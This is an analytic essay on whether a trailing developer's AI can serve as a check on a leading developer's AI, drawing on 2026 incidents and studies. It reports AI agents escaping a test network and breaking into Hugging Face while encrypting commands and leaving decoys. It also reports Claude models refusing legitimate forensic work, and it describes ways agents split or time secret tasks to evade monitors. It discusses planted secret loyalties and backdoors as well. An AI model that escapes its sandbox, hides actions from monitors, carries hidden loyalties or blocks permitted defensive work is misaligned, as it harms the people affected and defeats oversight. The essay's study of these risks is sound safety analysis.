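The result for the two linked organisations is weaker evidence about the models than it seems. alias2-mini set up its main barriers on the wrong machine and watched the wrong part of the network. The network's existing protections, such as strong passwords, did most to keep the attacker out. The run was also short. Even with no defender, the attacker had taken only three of the 15 machines in its first session of about four hours.

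Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report only one run for each pairing on the two most realistic networks, so luck may have decided some of them. The defenders had a map of the network, its administrator passwords and a 30-minute head start, but the team had written their instructions for Opus 4.6 and didn't adapt them for the smaller alias2-mini. Several of the researchers work at Alias Robotics, which appears to have made alias2-mini. No one has worked out how many months behind alias2-mini is, but judging by its attacks, it trails Opus 4.6 by far more than GLM-5.2 does. A defender half a year behind would presumably do better than alias2-mini and worse than an evenly matched one, but the experiment can't show where its result would lie between 34 minutes and eight hours.

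Shorter contests have been less informative. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) describes 20-minute matches in which two models had to attack each other's machines while protecting their own. The model alias1 played GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 over ten machines, and most results were ties. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a similar experiment that found no significant difference between how well AI agents attacked and defended. Perhaps 20 minutes is too short for either side to finish a long chain of steps, which is where a lead counts most.

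There is even less evidence about physical contests. In *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026), simulated drones controlled by language models guard an area with four gates. Each intruder's model decides whether to fly at a gate or dodge a nearby defender. This resembles the guard's garrisons around the capital, but the intruders always run on a cheap model, even when the defenders use one near the frontier. The experiment can show how much a better model helps the defenders, but it never tests a weaker defender against a stronger intruder, which is the pairing the guard would face.

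### Bargaining and hidden tasks

The reader of *War Claude* expected the most capable model to persuade the others. The closest experiments are on price bargaining. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), models bargained as buyers and sellers in a supply chain. Within one developer's family of models, the stronger model took a larger share in either role, mostly by holding out longer. GPT-5.2, for instance, gained more when it sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini than when it sold to a copy of itself. Between models from different developers, capability rank alone didn't predict which one gained more.

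A and B are different developers, so the second result applies to them, and it gives B some hope. Roles also affect the outcome. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) likewise found large differences between models, and the outcome depended much more on the seller's model than on the buyer's. However, haggling over a price is very different from persuading an army's software to change sides, and a well-built guard system would have no authority to make such a deal.

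Concealment is closer to what the guard's analysts would face. Researchers at Imperial College London and AISI gave AI agents ordinary programming work along with a secret task, such as copying out a password, and had other models monitor them for it. Clark reports that an agent could spread the secret task over several code changes or wait for one change that gave it natural cover, and no single monitor caught both strategies. When the task was spread out, the weakest standard monitor missed 93% of the successful attacks. Four monitors working together, some checking the code changes and some the agent's actions, still missed 47%.

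The researchers found the same pattern with several attacking and monitoring models, and they attribute it more to the problem itself than to any one model's ability. If that also holds for a secret loyalty, the state would gain more by having B's models watch A's in several ways than by waiting for B to close a gap of a few months. But it may not hold, because a loyalty that A has trained into a model's parameters leaves no suspicious code to read, and the agents in this experiment didn't have months to prepare against a monitor they knew to be weaker.

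## What trailing models have done as a check in practice

As far as the public knows, nobody has used one company's AI to stop another company's AI from helping someone seize a government. The closest episodes, all from 2026, had lower stakes. OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw a model for 18 days, and the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over terms of use. A trailing model clearly did useful work after the break-in. It is less clear how much any substitute had to do when Anthropic's models became unavailable.

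### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing some of its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark built from 898 real software flaws. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) explains that the benchmark measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had loosened the safeguards to see the most the models could do. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on general sale that month, and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release.

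The test network had no direct connection to the internet, but the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with program packages. They then took over a program that a customer of the hosting company Modal Labs had left open to anyone, and worked from there. Hugging Face believes the agents had guessed that it might host the test's solutions. They entered Hugging Face's network through the system that processes its datasets, stole passwords and spread to other parts of the network.

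| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July | The agents take their first recorded action in the attack |
| 11–12 July | Over the weekend, they spread through several of Hugging Face's internal clusters |
| 13 July | They take their last recorded action, about four and a half days after the first |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its own models did it |
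| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a detailed reconstruction |

Hugging Face first noticed the intrusion through an automated system that uses a language model, which the company did not name, to sort security alerts. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model to battle*, and Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, both credit Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with detecting the attack. But Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits GLM-5.2 only with the analysis afterwards.

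For that analysis, the staff had to go through more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried closed models through the developers' own services. The work involved submitting real attack commands, and the safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work.

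The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines and used it to put together a timeline, work out which credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later report, which adds that open-weight models, GLM-5.2 in particular, deciphered most of the commands the agents had encrypted.

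GLM-5.2 was able to study the attacking models' work even though AISI measured it as four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, and one of the attacking models was too new for anyone outside OpenAI to use. Willison emphasizes access, since the defenders couldn't get help from the stronger models while the attacking models had no such limits. Running GLM-5.2 in-house also kept the stolen passwords in the logs off another company's computers.

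### Why a weaker model could read the logs

The investigators had an unusual amount of evidence. While stopping the intrusion, they recovered some of the agents' records from the outside machine the agents had used as a base. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the final reconstruction had failed, and each failure could leave a trace. Forethought argues that an auditor with full records might spot a planted loyalty much more easily, and the same seems to apply here. An investigator who has the attacker's logs needs patience and a fair knowledge of hacking, but doesn't have to be a better hacker than the attacker.

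This part of exposing an attack therefore looks like a fixed-level job. A's next model won't make existing logs any harder to read, though it could make future ones harder by making fewer failed attempts or deleting its records afterwards. OpenAI's agents had already made the job somewhat adversarial by encrypting commands and leaving decoys, and GLM-5.2 coped with most of that. This doesn't show how well it would do against an intruder that knew which model would be reading the logs.

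The episode also doesn't establish how good a model has to be. A reader of Hugging Face's disclosure asked whether Qwen 3.6 27B, a much smaller model, would have been enough. The only relevant reply was that GLM-5.2 could run on a few small machines. So the required level is at or below GLM-5.2's, possibly well below. A state that wants such a model for defense could test this cheaply by giving old attack logs to several models of different sizes.

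### What GLM-5.2 did not do

GLM-5.2 did not prevent the break-in. The agents had spent a weekend inside the network before anyone used GLM-5.2 to study the attack, and they got into five datasets whose names and files suggest a connection with the test. If they wanted the solutions, they had probably reached them by then. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend slowed its response.

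It also isn't clear that GLM-5.2 helped remove the intruder. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen passwords. OpenAI credits Hugging Face's "security team and agents" with stopping the activity, but doesn't name the model behind those agents. The episode therefore doesn't prove that a trailing model can beat a leading one in a live contest for control of a network.

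The intruder was also fairly mild. Adrien Carreira, who worked on the reconstruction, pointed out that whenever the agents called a destructive command in the company's cloud, they used a setting that only simulates the result. A's chief executive would have no reason to make his models so careful. No human had ordered the attack, so nobody was waiting to take over when the agents ran into trouble. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, had assumed there were humans behind it and thought his company had won more easily because it caught the attack before they became involved.

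The analysis did not identify the attacker either. On 16 July Hugging Face still didn't know whether the agents ran on a closed model with its safeguards bypassed or on an open-weight one. OpenAI later disclosed that its models were responsible, and has said that its security team discovered the anomalous activity internally. Reuters, as cited by Forlini, reported that OpenAI realised this only after Hugging Face had gone public, and that its employees began to see signs of the escape over the weekend of 18–19 July. If so, Hugging Face's announcement may have given OpenAI a reason to check its own systems, which the log analysis could not do.

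OpenAI admitted to its intrusion, which was an accident. A developer carrying out a plot would keep quiet, and the guard might then be able to prove that it had been attacked but not by whom. That uncertainty could itself be dangerous. Schneier thinks there would have been an international crisis if the intruder had been a Chinese company's model, and for five days in July the public could not rule out that it was. A guard that detects an attack but can't identify the attacker could lead the government to blame a foreign power or the wrong supplier while A's vehicles are still on their way.

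### Whether a closed model could do the job next time

Developers can change the policies behind the refusals that led Hugging Face to use GLM-5.2. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted cyber defenders. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, complained that the safeguards had impaired defence and said there was no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese models perform freely. Hugging Face was more cautious and wrote that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

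Vetted access would probably be enough for most companies, but it would not be enough for the guard if A were the only developer granting it, for the same reason that Project Glasswing was a poor defence against Anthropic itself. The guard could get the same access from B if B had approved it before the attack began. Hugging Face advises choosing and vetting a capable model before an incident, and making sure it can run in-house. Preparing a trailing model in advance is one of the cheaper ways a state could use one, since it requires neither a second army nor a near-equal developer.

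Sherman uses the episode to argue against a ban on Chinese models in the United States. Under such a ban, he writes, Hugging Face would have had only the American models that refused to help. He overstates this, because the company could also have tried a Western open-weight model, although recent ones trail by more than the Chinese models do and nobody has reported whether one could have analyzed the logs. But Sherman is right that a ban has a drawback that may become visible only during an attack. He also accepts that a Chinese model could contain a backdoor. A backdoor would be less dangerous in log analysis on an isolated machine than in the guard's drones, although a compromised model might still omit evidence of its maker's activity from the timeline.

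### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and gave a small number of security partners Mythos 5, a less restricted version. On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, after Amazon researchers reported getting around Fable 5's safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

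The easiest substitute for Fable 5 came from Anthropic itself. The company told customers in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its other models would stay available, so they could go back to an older Claude model that same evening. Most of them had used Fable 5 for three days at most and had little time to build anything around it, so they lost only an upgrade. An army that had run its supply system on one model for two years would have a much harder time switching, and the suspension provides almost no evidence about that case.

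For some work, three days had been enough to make a difference. According to Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window*, the payments company Stripe used Fable 5 to overhaul 50 million lines of code in a day, a job its engineers had expected to take more than two months. A company that had planned a similar job for 13 June would still have finished sooner by waiting for Fable 5 to return than by working without it, though nobody knew that day how long the suspension would last.

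Customers who wanted a different developer also had a strong alternative in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which was level with Fable 5 in Epoch AI's scores from the middle of that month. But OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was not generally available in June. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Willison (2026) later judged GPT-5.6 Sol to be clearly in the same class as Fable and Mythos.

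Counting suppliers can overstate how independent they are. OpenAI and Anthropic are separate companies with separate models, yet the US government restricted the newest products of both within a few weeks. A foreign state that used one company's models for its army and the other's for its guard could have found both forces limited to older models at the same time. A secret loyalty planted at one company would not have affected the other's models, but an order from Washington could reach both. Only a model the state already held on its own machines would have been out of reach.

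Some commentators expected customers to switch to Chinese models. Politis claims that the restrictions accelerated the rise of cheaper Chinese models, and Fortune (2026) reported on 16 June that the previous week's four most-used models on OpenRouter, a platform offering many developers' models, were all from Chinese companies. But Fable 5 was on sale for much of that week, and these models were already popular for their price, so the ranking can't show that anyone replaced Fable 5 with DeepSeek.

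The German industrial company Siemens was better prepared than most. It told Reuters, for *Analysis-US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*, that it uses DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen alongside Nvidia's Nemotron and other American and European models. Such a company can move work between models without first finding a supplier, negotiating a contract and training its staff. It is not known whether Siemens had to move any work in June, but a state would need something close to its arrangement to replace A in days rather than months.

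### What the weaker models could already do

The report that led to the suspension also produced some evidence about whether other models could replace Fable 5. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. Many weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the code demonstrating the exploit.

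For this kind of routine security work, then, a follower's model could have fully replaced the leader's. Anthropic wanted its model back on sale and had an interest in making the findings look ordinary, so an independent replication would be useful. The result is also limited to routine work. Anthropic still considered Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, and its security partners had no equal substitute. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June, two weeks into the suspension.

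Since July, the service has passed requests that Fable 5's safeguards block to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. When Willison asked Fable 5 to proofread his article about the Hugging Face attack, the service switched him to a less capable model, which could presumably handle the task easily. The arrangement works because the developer built it in advance and both models run on the same service, so the user has nothing to install.

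### The Defense Department and Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department is closer to the hypothetical, because the government turned against the supplier and not just one model. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Anthropic was labeled a supply-chain risk in February 2026 and the department barred its products, so the threat to drop a leading developer was real.

A label and a ban carry out the threat, but they don't show whether the department replaced its supplier without loss. Judging that would require knowing which model took over each task, how long the handover took, and what the department's staff could no longer do afterwards. The open-weight models that Schneier on Security described as the Pentagon's fallback may have been doing different jobs from Claude.

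A dispute over contract terms is also an easy test of a substitute. A department that merely dislikes a supplier's conditions can keep using the old system while it tries the new one. If it suspected the supplier of planting a secret loyalty in the old system, every extra week of use would be a risk, and it might have to switch before the substitute was ready. B would need the same level of ability but have far less time to reach it.

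The government also went on working with Anthropic. By the end of June, Anthropic had spent ten weeks helping several departments and national security agencies with a new approach to advanced AI, and was offering government testers early access to its strongest models. This may be because no trailing developer could replace Mythos 5 at finding software flaws, or because different parts of the government wanted different things from the company. In either case, a ban by one department doesn't mean that the government as a whole can do without the leader.

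### Threats and inspections

There is less to report on trailing models as deterrents. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested an open-weight model that could exploit flaws before their fixes reached users, so it could do harm without having caught up with the leader. But nobody has used that ability to restrain a stronger developer. It would help the guard only if A's systems contained flaws of this kind, and A can keep the fixes for its own military software secret.

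Research on inspection generally finds that weaker models can catch some of a stronger model's misbehaviour but become less reliable as the gap between them grows. The Hugging Face episode doesn't contradict this, because GLM-5.2 examined what OpenAI's agents had done after an alarm had gone off. The guard's analysts would have to examine a model that had done nothing wrong yet and judge whether it would.

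### Fixed-level jobs, and very few cases

Reading an attacker's records is the job most likely to need only a fixed level of ability, because a model some months behind the leader did it in a real emergency. Anthropic's own tests suggest that finding ordinary software flaws is another such job. The everyday work that customers moved back to older models in June probably is too, since they had been using those models for it a week earlier. None of these jobs required a model close to the leader, and in each case it mattered more that the weaker model was available and would do the work.

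A single success shows the state that trailing models can reconstruct such an attack, but it is weak evidence of how often they would succeed. Even if they could reconstruct only one attack in 20, they would have a 5% chance of succeeding on the first try. Ruling out a success rate below 80% with 95% confidence would take about 14 successes in 14 attempts.

The incidents that become public are not a representative sample either. Hugging Face's business is hosting AI models, so it had the chips and engineers to set up GLM-5.2 during a crisis, which a ministry of transport might not have. During the same attack, OpenAI's agents also used exposed passwords to enter four accounts on four other services, and OpenAI was still notifying the owners at the end of July. Some of those owners may have learned of the break-in only from OpenAI, in which case no model they were using, leading or trailing,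 had revealed it.

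## Whether the leader's advantage shrinks or grows

A state that divides its forces between A and B will probably keep both contracts for years, so it needs to know whether B can stay close. Trailing developers have stayed close so far with far less computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), yet in the summer of 2026 Z.ai's best model was only months behind. But AI now does part of AI research, and a leader with the best research models might gain a permanent lead.

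### Keeping up with a tenth of the compute

Epoch AI considers three ways a developer with few chips could keep up: inventing better methods than the leader, copying the leader's methods, or training on the leader's outputs.

A follower could overtake the leaders only by inventing new techniques. A shortage of chips pushes developers to economise, and DeepSeek has invented several money-saving techniques. But testing new ideas also takes chips, and some ideas save more on larger training runs. The leaders can also hire better researchers, since junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Epoch AI thinks the leaders probably invent faster than their followers.

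Copying a result is easier once someone has shown that it is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little about the system was public. Researchers also carry knowledge with them when they change jobs, for example from OpenAI to the French developer Mistral. But people and ideas also move towards the leaders, and a leader can read a follower's papers. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

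A known capability also takes less compute to reproduce over time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. Training runs have meanwhile grown at least fourfold a year. At fourfold growth, the two trends together multiply a developer's effective compute by twelve each year. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and the same methods would therefore reach each level ln 10 / ln 12 ≈ 0.93 years, or about 11 months, after the leader. If training on the leader's outputs cut the disadvantage from tenfold to threefold, the lag would drop to about five months.

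Those two figures are close to the range of lags that testers found for Chinese models in 2026. The calculation is crude, because it assumes that everyone learns of new methods at once. By this calculation, a slowdown in spending wouldn't necessarily help the follower. If both developers stopped enlarging their training runs, the same tenfold disadvantage would mean a lag of 25 months.

### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

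Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but the method works poorly if the new model is too small. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics contest. A model distilled from it with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

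The accusation is much more serious for MiniMax than for DeepSeek. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens. If the other two developers' exchanges were as long as MiniMax's, Moonshot collected about 26 billion tokens and DeepSeek just over one billion. Developers have distilled R1 with about four billion tokens. DeepSeek may have got more from each exchange, since it used Claude partly to grade other answers, but 150,000 exchanges can't explain much of its progress unless they were unusually valuable.

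Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it supports export controls on chips and argues that these campaigns make the controls look less effective than they are. It says it traced the accounts through network addresses and other records, which outsiders can't check. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins. Anthropic answers that the three developers broke its terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China.

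The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that in July the US government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. Fable 5 had been on sale for only a few weeks in total by then, so Moonshot would have had little time to collect outputs and train on them, though the MiniMax episode suggests that a prepared developer can start within a day.

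Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces a tenfold compute disadvantage severalfold but doesn't eliminate it. Models usually learn to reason through long tasks by trial and error, so a follower still has to build its own training environments and pay to run them.

### What a copier gives up

A developer that learns from the leader's outputs can't learn what the leader doesn't show. The Decoder suggests this is why Kimi K3 did so badly at building exploits. Claude's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would contain few examples of the skill. This is plausible, but Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by September. Evidently, a follower can acquire a withheld ability in some other way, after a delay.

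The leader can lengthen that delay by offering its best model only to selected customers. Anthropic is also developing ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for distillation without making them worse for ordinary users.

Distillation can make the guard less independent in ways that benchmarks don't reveal. The state hired B because B's engineers work without A's models. If B trains on A's outputs to keep up, A can slow B down by closing its accounts. B's models might also pick up the blind spots of A's models, so that the same trick would work on both forces. If A's chief executive knew which accounts belonged to B, he could even choose what outputs they received. The state could ask B to disclose where its training data came from, and accept a somewhat longer lag to keep B independent.

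### How a leader might pull away

The simplest way for a leader to widen its advantage is to buy more chips. Epoch AI thinks the overall difference in compute between US and Chinese developers hasn't changed much so far, which would explain why the lag hasn't either. But US companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, while export controls limit what Chinese developers can buy. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, and Tang Jie of Z.ai has said it may be widening.

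A lead can also reinforce itself. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the think tank RAND, Sytsma (2026) models two rival economies whose AI can replace human workers. The leader's better AI gets more use, which produces data for improving it and profits for buying more hardware. Under thousands of assumptions, the simulated rivals either converged or drifted apart until even a modest early lead became extreme dominance. The leader could pull away even if its AI never improved itself. A companion essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, points out that Britain's industrial advances spread to other countries despite Britain's efforts to stop them, so the outcome depends on whether the leader's advantage builds faster than it spreads to rivals.

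Sytsma's results are about countries and assume AI far more capable than today's, but they suggest that a state should support its second supplier early. In the simulations, the follower gained much more by acting while the economic gap was small than by trying harder later. A contract to supply the guard gives B revenue and experience, which would help B most while it is still close behind the leader.

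Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* mentions that leaders can also lobby for regulations that slow competitors down. It adds that a company that keeps its innovations secret instead of selling them loses income and may fall behind one that sells them.

The greatest worry is that the leader will use its models to do its AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI can help make smarter AI.

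### Four months that become forty

Suppose B is *L* months behind A, and both advance at the same pace. Once A's models reach a certain level of ability, they make its research run *m* times faster. B reaches that level *L* months later and speeds up by the same factor. In those *L* months, A makes progress that would have taken *m* × *L* months at the old pace. After that, both move at the new speed and the gap stays that size.

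The next table uses a lag of four months. It converts progress into points at 14 points a year, the ECI's growth rate since September 2024 as measured by Epoch AI. The last column assumes that the time horizon doubled every four months at the old pace.

| Speed-up (*m*) | Lag | Gap, in months of progress at the old pace | Gap in ECI points | A's time horizon compared with B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
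| 1 (no change) | 4 months | 4 | 5 | 2 times |
| 2 | 4 months | 8 | 9 | 4 times |
| 3 | 4 months | 12 | 14 | 8 times |
| 10 | 4 months | 40 | 47 | About 1,000 times |

B is never more than four months behind. If the state wants B to replace A at routing supplies, it waits four months, as before. But in a contest over the guard's networks, B's opponent would be further ahead of it than any leader was of its follower in the 2026 tests, even at *m* = 3.

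The higher values are speculative, but some forecasters take them seriously. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives roughly a 60% chance that, once AI has automated AI research, at least three years of progress would fit into one year, which means an average *m* of 3 or more. It gives about a 20% chance of at least ten years of progress in one year.

### Copying in the model

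The calculation so far has B catching up only through its own research. Now let *G* be the gap in months of progress at the old pace. A advances by *m* each month, B's own research adds *f*, and copying closes a share *c* of the gap. The gap then grows by *m* − *f* − *cG* a month, and it stops changing when:

*G* = (*m* − *f*) / *c*

To use invented numbers, if B's own research is half as fast as A's and copying closes an eighth of the gap each month, the gap settles at four months. The table shows what happens when A's research triples in speed.

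| What speeds up threefold | *m* | *f* | *c* | Gap in old-pace months | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.5 | 1/8 | 4 | 4 months |
| A's research only | 3 | 0.5 | 1/8 | 20 | 6.7 months |
| Both developers' research | 3 | 1.5 | 1/8 | 12 | 4 months |
| Both developers' research, and copying | 3 | 1.5 | 3/8 | 4 | 1.3 months |

The third row gives the same answer as *m* × *L*. The fourth is much better for the guard, because the gap in ability stays the same if copying speeds up as much as research. B's own AI might well help it reconstruct A's methods faster, but some parts of copying may not speed up. If a training run still took three months, B would always be at least three months behind, and at *m* = 3 A would make nine months of old-pace progress in that time. A can also hold its models back. If B can then copy only models that are two months old, the gap grows by another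 six months of old-pace progress.

A follower that does no research of its own has *f* = 0, so its gap settles at *m*/*c*. It can keep pace with the leader indefinitely but can't catch up.

Copying may also speed up the whole field. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, like the one used for epidemics. It compares how much each improvement helps produce the next with how quickly further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, small gains grow from one generation of models to the next. If each of two laboratories gets 0.8 from its own improvements and 0.4 from the other's, neither reaches 1 alone, but together they reach 1.2.

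In Burtsev's simulations, the gap in capability between closed laboratories slowly widened. A group that shared its improvements went from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI in 2.8 years, while the closed laboratories took 6.1 years. The settings are illustrative, so the exact times mean little. But a state that promotes sharing to keep B close to A might end up with two evenly matched suppliers whose models improve faster than anyone can inspect them.

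### How much AI speeds up AI research

Cunningham and colleagues, who are economists and METR researchers, ask whether progress could keep accelerating with no growth in staff or chips. This requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1: how much methods improve with research effort, how much research effort rises with AI capability, and how much capability rises with better methods. On the ECI scale, they estimate the first at about 1 and the third at about 6.5. The second must then exceed 1/6.5, so each additional ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

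Cunningham and colleagues put the recent productivity gain at no more than about 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them roughly four times as productive in the spring of 2026. In February 2025, with a model that scored 16 points lower than Opus 4.8, studies hadn't clearly shown any gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, but Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gain. If productivity only doubled, the gain was about 4% per point. To reach the threshold, the engineers would have needed to become more than nine times as productive.

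The figure is probably rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

Several bottlenecks could still stop an acceleration. Research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how far extra labour can substitute for those chips, but their results were inconclusive. AI may also improve only part of the process. If half the cost of training came from steps that AI couldn't improve, eliminating the other half would only double efficiency.

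A leader can pull away without crossing the 15% threshold, because *m* × *L* requires only one speed-up that reaches the leader first. There is little direct evidence on *m*. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace. METR's November estimate for Anthropic's Model 4 was about 1.9, and possibly 3. The two findings may not measure the same thing, since faster research doesn't always mean faster progress, but both are consistent with *m* being a little under 2. At that value, a four-month lag is worth almost eight months of progress at the old pace.

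Cunningham and colleagues expect any acceleration to come first in work that is easy to check, such as software and mathematics. Hacking is probably also easy to check, because an exploit either works or it doesn't. The guard might therefore see A's models improve rapidly at breaking into networks but not at judging an ambiguous order.

### Lags that shrink and lags that grow

The published data are mixed on whether followers are catching up. AISI's hacking estimates and SemiAnalysis's catch-up times show that the lag of open-weight models is shrinking, while the 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks suggests it is growing. Epoch AI's two averages are too close to each other to show a trend.

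Part of the disagreement may come from when each series begins. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a leading laboratory jumps ahead with an advance, then the others work out what it did and close the gap. A series that starts just after such a jump will show followers catching up. The 17-benchmark comparison shows the lag growing from the release of DeepSeek's R1, when a follower had just caught up. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed US ones by an average of seven months since 2023, but the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. Because the gap varies so much, a change over half a year is weak evidence of a long-run trend.

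The leaders' pace has changed much more clearly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), which followers could adopt too. Even so, a follower that stayed four months behind went from trailing by about two and a half points to trailing by nearly five. This is a mild real case of *m* × *L*, with *m* at 1.9.

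### When the leader stops

A leader can also give up part of its lead voluntarily. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause that August in some training of its latest models, and a delay of its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). After another incident in September, OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models. OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

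If the leader pauses for two weeks and the trailing developer doesn't, a four-month lead shrinks to three and a half months. If both pause at about the same time, as OpenAI and Anthropic did that summer, the gap between them hardly changes, and everyone behind them gains on both. If the leader instead cancels a release, it keeps its capabilities, but rivals have no new model to distil and the state underestimates the lead.

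None of these pauses had a lasting effect on the rankings. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was level with Anthropic's best model on the ECI by 17 November, though nobody outside OpenAI knows what it would have released without the interruptions. A pause would set a developer back further after a speed-up. At *m* = 10, two weeks without research would lose five months of progress at the old pace, so a leader would be most reluctant to pause when its lead was growing fastest.

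Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer do so if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If every developer followed such a rule, pauses would reduce large leads and leave small ones unchanged, which is what a state with two suppliers wants. But by keeping B level with A, the state would ensure that neither company had a large enough lead to pause under the rule.

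### Signs that a lead is compounding

The usual, backward-looking measure of lag would give the state little warning of a growing lead. Suppose A is four months ahead when its research triples in speed, while B's continues at the same pace. Four months later, B has just reached the level at which A sped up, so the backward-looking lag is still four months. But B now needs 12 months to reach A's present level. The state would therefore have to forecast B's progress, or watch the score gap on tests that neither developer has mastered.

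Fast progress is not enough to show that a lead is compounding. Burtsev points out that more money and more chips can speed research up without making improvements feed on one another, and that a process which has just begun to compound may look like ordinary growth. The following observations would be more telling, especially if several appeared together:

- The score gap between A and B grows over several successive releases, while the lag in months stays the same or rises.
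- A's progress accelerates although its spending on chips and staff doesn't.
- Each new model raises A's research productivity by more than the last one did, and the gain approaches 15% per ECI point.
- One developer keeps the top position for many months, after two years in which models typically held it for weeks.
- A's internal models move further ahead of the ones it sells.

By November 2026 the public record didn't show this pattern. Anthropic and OpenAI were still trading the lead, and estimates of research productivity were below the threshold. But outsiders can fully observe only the fourth sign. Cunningham and colleagues list figures developers could publish to reveal the others, including how fast their methods improve, how they divide research spending between people and chips, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. A state that pays both A and B could make disclosing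 those figures a condition of the contract.
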